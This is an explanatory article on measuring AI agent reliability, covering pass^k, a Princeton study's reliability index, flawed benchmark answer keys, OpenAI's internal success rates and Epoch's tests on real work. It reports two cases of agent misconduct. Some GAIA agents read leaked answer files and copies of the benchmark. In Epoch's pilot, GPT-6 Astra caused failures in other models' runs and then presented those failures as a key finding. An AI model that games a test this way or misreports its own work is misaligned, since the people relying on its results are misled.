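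A company with thousands of customers needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

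An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%, and a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth scores 90% on both measures, whatever the number of attempts.

In practice researchers have only a few runs per task. If c of n runs succeeded, they estimate pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in c inflates the square.

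In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 60.4% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^4 was 38.3%. Its pass^4 would have been 13% (0.604^4) if it had the same chance of success on every task, and 60.4% if it always solved the same tasks. The actual figure is about halfway between the two, so GPT-4o's failures clustered on some tasks, as GPT-5's later did in METR's tests. From a single attempt to pass^4, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 69.2% to 46.2% on retail tasks and from 46.0% to 22.5% on airline tasks.

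Scores have since risen a good deal. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor from 2025, Claude Fable 5 succeeds 79.9% of the time at about 92 cents per task, and inclusionAI's Ling 3.1 Flash succeeds 79.3% of the time at about 3 cents. Both rates are still only about 0.7 nines. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to the providers that run each model, now uses the test to compare providers. Its *τ²-Bench* page explains that the test has a "high floor" and is a poor measure of capability.

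### What the Princeton study tested

Rabanser and colleagues extended repeated testing well beyond pass^k. The final version of their study, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants in which an agent searches the web, reads files and runs code to find a short factual answer. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

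The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions, then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They injected timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. They also changed the format of the tools, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

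From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | For outcomes, (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives rewording, faults and new formats | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
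| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The overall reliability index is the average of the first three, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that averaging doesn't obscure rare severe failures. The index does not include accuracy, so an agent with an index of 0.89 does not necessarily work 89% of the time.

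The study also splits predictability into two parts. Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which tasks to hand to a person.

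### Results

Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, while the reliability index rose much less. On Princeton's dashboard, average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and the index ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in the index on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of actions makes consistent behavior easier, while GAIA's open web searches can go wrong in more ways.

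The difference in pace depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent had an index of 0.69, which left only 0.31 to gain. From the lowest score to the highest, the index rose by 58% of the distance to a perfect score, and accuracy rose by 76%. Accuracy still improved more, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw numbers.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But on τ-bench every model was badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had begun to improve.

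Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, scored only 0.57 for discrimination, while the least accurate scored 0.73. If a company wanted the most accurate agent to pass doubtful cases to a person, the agent's own confidence would be almost no help in identifying them.

The agents also followed rules more often. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, completed 36% of tasks without a violation, and GPT-5.5 completed 94%. The violations that remained were nearly as serious as before, with an average severity of 0.60 for GPT-5.5 and 0.70 for Haiku on a scale where 1 is the worst. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

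The severity score is easy to misread because it covers only the tasks on which an agent broke a rule. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) called Gemini 3 Pro "terrible" at avoiding potentially catastrophic mistakes because it scored 25% on this metric, but an agent that broke a rule on only one of 1,000 tasks could get the same score.

Most agents coped well with injected faults and changed formats, but the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the study's pseudocode, the test program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of all tool calls return an error to the agent.

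Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, the most accurate agent kept 88% of its normal accuracy, falling from 79% to about 70%. Others kept as little as 66%. Rabanser and colleagues think a small misreading matters more on GAIA because it can lead the agent to a different search, whereas on τ-bench most readings lead to the same few tool calls.

Agents' consistency across runs stayed low. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

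### How consistency can fall as an agent improves

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's runs agree, and an agent that fails every time agrees with itself perfectly. The formula (2p − 1)² gives these scores:

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% on every task | 1 | 0% |
| 10% on every task | 0.64 | nearly 0% |
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0.4% |
| 90% on every task | 0.64 | 43% |
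| 99% on every task | 0.96 | 92% |
| 99.9% on every task | 0.996 | 99.2% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 1 | 90% |

An agent's consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0 as its success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, then returns to 0.64 at 90%. Consistency could therefore have stayed flat over two years because agents started to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The score also changes little at high success rates, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.04. With only five runs per task, chance also raises the scores slightly, so an agent with a 90% success rate would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

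Accuracy and outcome consistency together determine pass^2, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p² equals p − p(1 − p). With an adjustment for having five runs per task, the estimate is

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

Adding the last term instead of subtracting it gives pass@2. The next table applies this to figures from the GAIA page, Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and the τ-bench pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

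| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | pass@2 | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 18% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 75% | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 13% | 28% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 54% | 67% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 74% | 85% | 0.89 |

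On GAIA, Haiku has a much higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5 and ties with the three highest-ranked agents. But GPT-5.5 succeeds in both of two attempts about six times as often. That measure, pass^2, is more useful to someone who needs the work done, and it rose a great deal. GPT-5.5's results are still erratic, since it solves 75% of the tasks at least once in two attempts but only 50% both times.

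The models' settings may also have affected the comparison. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could, though rounding differences and varying server loads can still change an answer. Six of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, are reasoning models whose temperature users can't set. These ran at their default settings, and the extra randomness may explain some of their inconsistency.

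### How accuracy enters the index

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise them. The predictability formula only partly achieves this. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, (c − y)² is 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so its predictability score equals its accuracy and rises with it.

Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the index rises by only about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy, though the two are closely correlated (about 0.92). Predictability accounts for roughly three quarters of that slope and nearly two thirds of the index's gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. Most models are badly overconfident on that benchmark, so higher accuracy can improve predictability by bringing their results closer to their confidence. Much of the moderate gain there may therefore reflect higher accuracy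 rather than a separate improvement.

Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the index. The rest of the consistency dimension depends on whether the agent took similar actions and used similar resources across runs, which an owner may not care about. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes after. Both orders can complete the sale, but charging first does more harm if the agent is interrupted halfway through. But they agree that an agent used for brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time, and they suggest leaving out metrics that don't suit the job.

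### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, others required flight cancellations that the policy prohibited, and some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

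Removing the bad tasks changed the scores more than most new models do. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1, the model's accuracy was 49.6% on all 50 tasks and 72.3% on the 26 good ones. These figures imply that it passed only 25% of its runs on the flawed tasks. In March 2026, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks listed 58.8% as the best accuracy of any agent on the full set. The best accuracy on the corrected set was 83.1%. The correction therefore raised the best score from 0.39 nines to 0.77 without any improvement in the agents. The 2024 airline results came from the full set, so they probably understated the ability of agents at the time.

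Wrong answer keys affect the other metrics in different ways. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Removing the flawed tasks raised o1's predictability from 0.64 to 0.75 and its index from 0.76 to 0.80. Consistency did not improve reliably across agents. An agent that gives the right answer five times is marked wrong all five times if the key is wrong, which counts as perfect consistency.

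GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. A file with the correct answer was in a folder the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked both routes for the final version. They also fixed a bug that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Because of these problems, the earlier scores had been too high on some tasks and too low on others.

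### The error in the preprint

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, miscalculated outcome consistency. It divided the variance of each task's results by p(1 − p), but calculated that variance with a formula meant for estimating the variance of a larger population from a sample. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The score was one minus this ratio, which is negative, and the program replaced negative scores with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0 instead of the 0.36 given by the corrected formula.

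In effect, the preprint reported the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers independently noticed this error. Correcting it can only raise a score. Average outcome consistency on the dashboard now ranges from 55% to 87% across agents. When Rabanser and colleagues announced the preprint, they gave a range of 30% to 75% for a somewhat different set of models.

The pattern across benchmarks also changed. Kahn reported from the preprint that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one seventh as fast on τ-bench, but τ-bench shows the larger gains in the final version. The researchers corrected the formula, closed the leaks and added newer models between the two versions, and any of these changes could have contributed. The contrast between structured and open-ended tasks is therefore less certain than the broader finding that the index rose more slowly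 than accuracy.

### Whether high accuracy makes the index redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current agents are far from that. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their owners can plan around the failures.

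Accuracy starts to guarantee consistency before it reaches 100%. For an average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. For this metric, the objection is therefore weak for agents at 80% and fairly strong at 99%. It is weaker for robustness, because an agent can score 99% with a benchmark's wording and much lower with a customer's.

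The researchers also argue that agents will stay far from perfect because the field keeps building harder benchmarks, but that reasoning is weak when a company needs an agent for a fixed job. An airline's refund requests don't get harder when researchers publish a new test, so an agent could in principle reach several nines of reliability on them while scoring 50% on the newest benchmark.

In their post about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues doubted that agents based on language models were on track for the three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) that would make the distinction unimportant in high-stakes work. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, imply a gain of one nine every 12 to 20 months. At that pace, a customer-service agent at 80% would reach three nines in about two to four years, but the Princeton data don't show that service agents improve that fast.

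### Limits of the evidence

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They used only one program per benchmark to connect the models to tools, and other programs could give different results. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they made it before running the experiments. They add that zero temperature may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

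A review on PREreview, a site where researchers assess papers before publication, recommended accepting the preprint but questioned the equal weights in the index. In financial services, a broken rule costs far more than an unpredictable computing bill, and the study offers little guidance on adjusting the weights. The reviewer also objected that models report their own confidence and that the harm scores rely on another language model's judgment. Rabanser and colleagues defend self-reported confidence as the only method open to ordinary customers, who can't see inside the models.

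The reviewer suspected that the index might count overlapping properties twice. This is not a problem for calibration, since only the squared-error formula enters the overall score, but the overlap with accuracy is more serious.

There are also too few tasks and runs to measure many nines. With 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a standard error of about seven percentage points as an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks. On a single task, an agent that succeeds 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five successes exclude only failure rates above 45%. Even if an agent passed all 130 runs on τ-bench, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate on those 26 tasks was below 2.3%, or 1.6 nines.

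Engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure. Rabanser and colleagues didn't use this definition because, they argue, nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for a general agent, what mix of requests to expect or which conditions to allow. They call their metrics a working substitute until the field settles these questions. A company with one particular job for an agent can settle them sooner by writing down what counts as a failure and testing the agent on a random sample of its customers' requests.

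## Agents in real work in 2026 compared with their benchmark scores

Companies rarely publish how often their agents succeed at ordinary work, but OpenAI has begun to do so for the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

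Benchmark scores from the same year are much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's new model, reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

### OpenAI's and Google's internal figures

OpenAI's average covers very different jobs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but failed at 75% of complex requests for inference code, which runs a finished model for users.

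OpenAI described its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could make the reported success rate too high or too low. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%.

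Success without help is a strict measure. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to the same report, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone finished about one in three tasks of four to eight hours, which is compatible with OpenAI's claim because the research intern is defined as working under human direction.

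OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and The Rundown AI reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. In interviews, researchers still criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". The break-even formula implies that an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using if a researcher notices the failures quickly and loses little from them.

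Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate their agents' 80% time horizons. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

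### How the choice of scale changes a forecast

Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours, but their failure rate fell only from 77% to 54%. In nines, the gain was

log10(0.77/0.54) ≈ 0.15

in seven months. At that pace, each nine takes about 45 months.

Statisticians often measure such changes in log-odds instead. For a success rate p, the log-odds are

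ln(p/(1 − p))

The agents' log-odds of success rose from −1.21 in March to −0.16 in October, about 0.15 a month. A success rate of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, and 99% to 4.60. If the log-odds keep rising at the same pace, the agents will reach 90% after about 16 months and 99% after another 16.

| What keeps rising at the same pace | Time from 46% to 90% | Time from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
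| Percentage points | 13 months | 3 months |
| Log-odds | 16 months | 16 months |
| Nines | 33 months | 45 months |

These forecasts are illustrations, and OpenAI published none of them. They extend two data points from a changing mix of tasks, and their dates for reaching 99% range from early 2028 to 2033. The forecast in percentage points cannot hold beyond 16 months, because after that it passes 100%.

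A better argument for log-odds is that the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by the same amount every month if an agent's time horizon grows exponentially and METR's log-logistic curve keeps its slope. Above 90% success, this rise adds nines at a nearly steady rate, here about one every 15 or 16 months, which is within the range of 12 to 20 months calculated from METR's trend. Below 50%, doubling the success rate removes only a small share of the failures, so the figure of 45 months per nine poorly predicts how long later nines will take.

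Even the log-odds forecast gives implausible results for OpenAI's longer tasks. Success on tasks of four to eight hours would reach 90% after about 15 months and 99% after about 28, in both cases sooner than on tasks of two to four hours. Agents are unlikely to become more reliable on longer tasks than on shorter ones of the same kind, so chance or changes in what researchers delegated may explain part of the rise.

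The Rundown AI also notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring requests and 25% of requests for inference code. If researchers first ask only for inference code and later make monitoring 39% of their requests, the success rate rises from 25% to 46% even though the agent is no better. Monitoring work at OpenAI increased notably between January and August, but its researchers also began to delegate higher-level tasks, which could have lowered the success rate. The overall effect of the changing mix is therefore unclear.

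### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. METR had not measured a horizon for every model he wanted to compare, so he used the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

He then converted the index scores into METR time horizons. Such a conversion uses models that have both an index score and a measured horizon to estimate how the horizon grows with the score, then applies that relationship to newer models. The benchmark figures in his comparison are therefore estimates from other benchmarks, not METR measurements.

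OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was 12 minutes, and Google's was nine. When Naam compared matching models, the benchmark-derived horizons were between six and seven hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A separate estimate for the most capable models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

He made the same comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress, and found ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted.

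OpenAI's published success rates roughly support his figure for the internal horizon. The next table gives the horizons from log-logistic curves drawn through the success rates for the two groups of tasks, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. His conclusion about growth depends a lot on the choice of 80%. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, not far below the 3.9-fold growth that METR's latest doubling time implies.

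A ratio of 33 also looks smaller when converted to time, because it is about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents in October 2026 had about the same 50% horizon on researchers' requests as GPT-5 had on METR's original tasks 14 months earlier. But treating the gap as a delay assumes that real work will follow the benchmark trend, and the nearly flat 80% horizon is evidence against that.

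### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three replies from critics: that the index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies whose data he used, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible.

The index mixes abilities that matter to different degrees in AI research. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software. Because METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields, converting the overall score to a time horizon may give too high a figure for a model that is especially good at mathematics.

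METR's measurements suggest that the conversion inflated the largest ratios. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. If horizons kept doubling at METR's latest rate, the best model would have reached about four and a half hours by September, a sixth of Naam's 26.7 hours. That would still be about 22 times OpenAI's internal horizon, so the choice of index explains much of the 133-fold gap, but not all of it.

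There is some evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

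Neither figure is a success rate, so neither gives a horizon to compare with OpenAI's. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's and that it had METR redact the most compelling evidence. A lead by Anthropic would also explain only part of Naam's result. OpenAI's and Google's data might then understate what the best agents do, but OpenAI's own models would still do much worse on its researchers' tasks than their index scores suggest.

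Impossible tasks could explain more. Suppose that 15% of researchers' requests are impossible, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist or the idea cannot work. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, close to GPT-5's in METR's tests, this makes the 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. An unchanging share of impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80% horizon hardly grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

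Estimates of how much work agents finish can reasonably count impossible tasks as failures, because the researcher who delegated them still gets no result. But a person would fail at those tasks too. OpenAI's success rates have no comparison group of people who attempted the same requests, and the people METR timed failed at many of its tasks.

METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimates how long a person would have taken. If OpenAI's estimates were three times too low, the internal horizon would also be three times too short, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to 11.

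METR published its latest update the day before Naam's essay, so it doesn't address his argument, but Kinniment and colleagues had also found weaker results on tasks that require judgment. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working to improve its tests. He attributes part of the gap to automatic grading. Most benchmarks are graded by programs, which can grade only tasks with a clear result, and much real work doesn't have one. The direction of his result is therefore more convincing than its size.

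### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI gives models work that its employees regularly do and judges the output by the standards it applies to theirs, without automatic grading. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing each task's requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

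Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

A capable agent can produce a misleading result. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

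Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

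A model can average 82% on a rubric without producing any acceptable work, because the work has to meet every requirement of a task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. The model completes the whole task 1% of the time if that probability is 65%, and 14% of the time if it is 82%. It needs 99% per requirement to complete nine tasks in ten. Rubric scores can therefore rise for a long time before a company can hand over any work, and a small further gain may then let it hand over a lot.

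The test has too few tasks to measure small success rates. A model that fails all 11 tasks might still succeed at up to 24% of similar ones, by the same calculation as for a flawless test drive. Removing tasks that AI can do also keeps the measured success rate low. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

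Rankings also depend on the tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law, biology and chip design, but they called it bad at software engineering. On Epoch's work it was 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a company can't tell from either ranking which model would do its own work better.

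### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of paid work, contains 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% and reports that the whole increase took eight months. The newer models had better supporting software, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

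The choice of scale matters even more at such low success rates. Agents would match professionals on 90% of the projects after about 15 months if the log-odds kept rising at the same pace, but would need more than nine years if they kept gaining nines at the same pace. Two scores this close to zero can't show which forecast is better.

A reader of Epoch's October post, commenting as Foundation's Edge, cited an analysis of the index in which 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. Files that don't open would be easier to catch than substandard work, because a program can often detect them, while a client usually has to judge whether an animation is good enough.

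### Agents in companies

Companies outside the AI industry already use agents, but usually restrict what they may decide. The examples in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) include Duke Energy, where agents coordinate simulations of the electrical grid and engineers review the results. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis.

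If errors compound, a person at the end of such a chain has many mistakes to catch. If 75 agents each did their part correctly 99% of the time and any error made the memo wrong, only 47% of the memos would be correct. Later agents may repair some errors, however, and many may not affect the conclusion.

Many trials never lead to regular use. At the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, 88% of AI trial projects never went into wide use. Unreliable agents are only one possible reason. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched a support agent for fans, and even a perfect agent would have had to wait for that work. Lorica also warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

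A survey by the news site VentureBeat suggests that companies became more cautious about unsupervised agents in the summer of 2026. VentureBeat asked whether organizations let agents make some changes to live systems without human review after automated tests passed, or were preparing to allow this within a year. Among organizations with autonomous agents, the share that said yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

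The August figure is the sum of the 32% that already allowed such changes for low-risk cases and the 24% that were working toward allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the drop. About 118 of August's 140 respondents were from organizations with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A change in who answered is a more plausible explanation. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, and the share who made final purchasing decisions rose from 44% to 53%. Plumb points out that the drop also appeared among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

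But other answers changed just as sharply. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents may have differed from the July ones in ways that job titles don't show. The survey is better evidence that many companies kept human review in August than that nearly a fifth changed their minds in a month.

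Companies' own tests also missed failures. Of the respondents whose organizations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% said at least one had passed internal tests and then caused a failure for customers in the previous 12 months.

This percentage depends partly on how many features each company released, so it does not measure how often the tests miss a problem. If every company released ten features, and each feature had a 9% chance of passing the tests and later failing, 61% of the companies would see at least one such failure. If every company released 100, a chance of just under 1% would give the same result. The survey is therefore compatible with tests that let through about one bad feature for every ten released or one for every 100, a difference of one nine of reliability.
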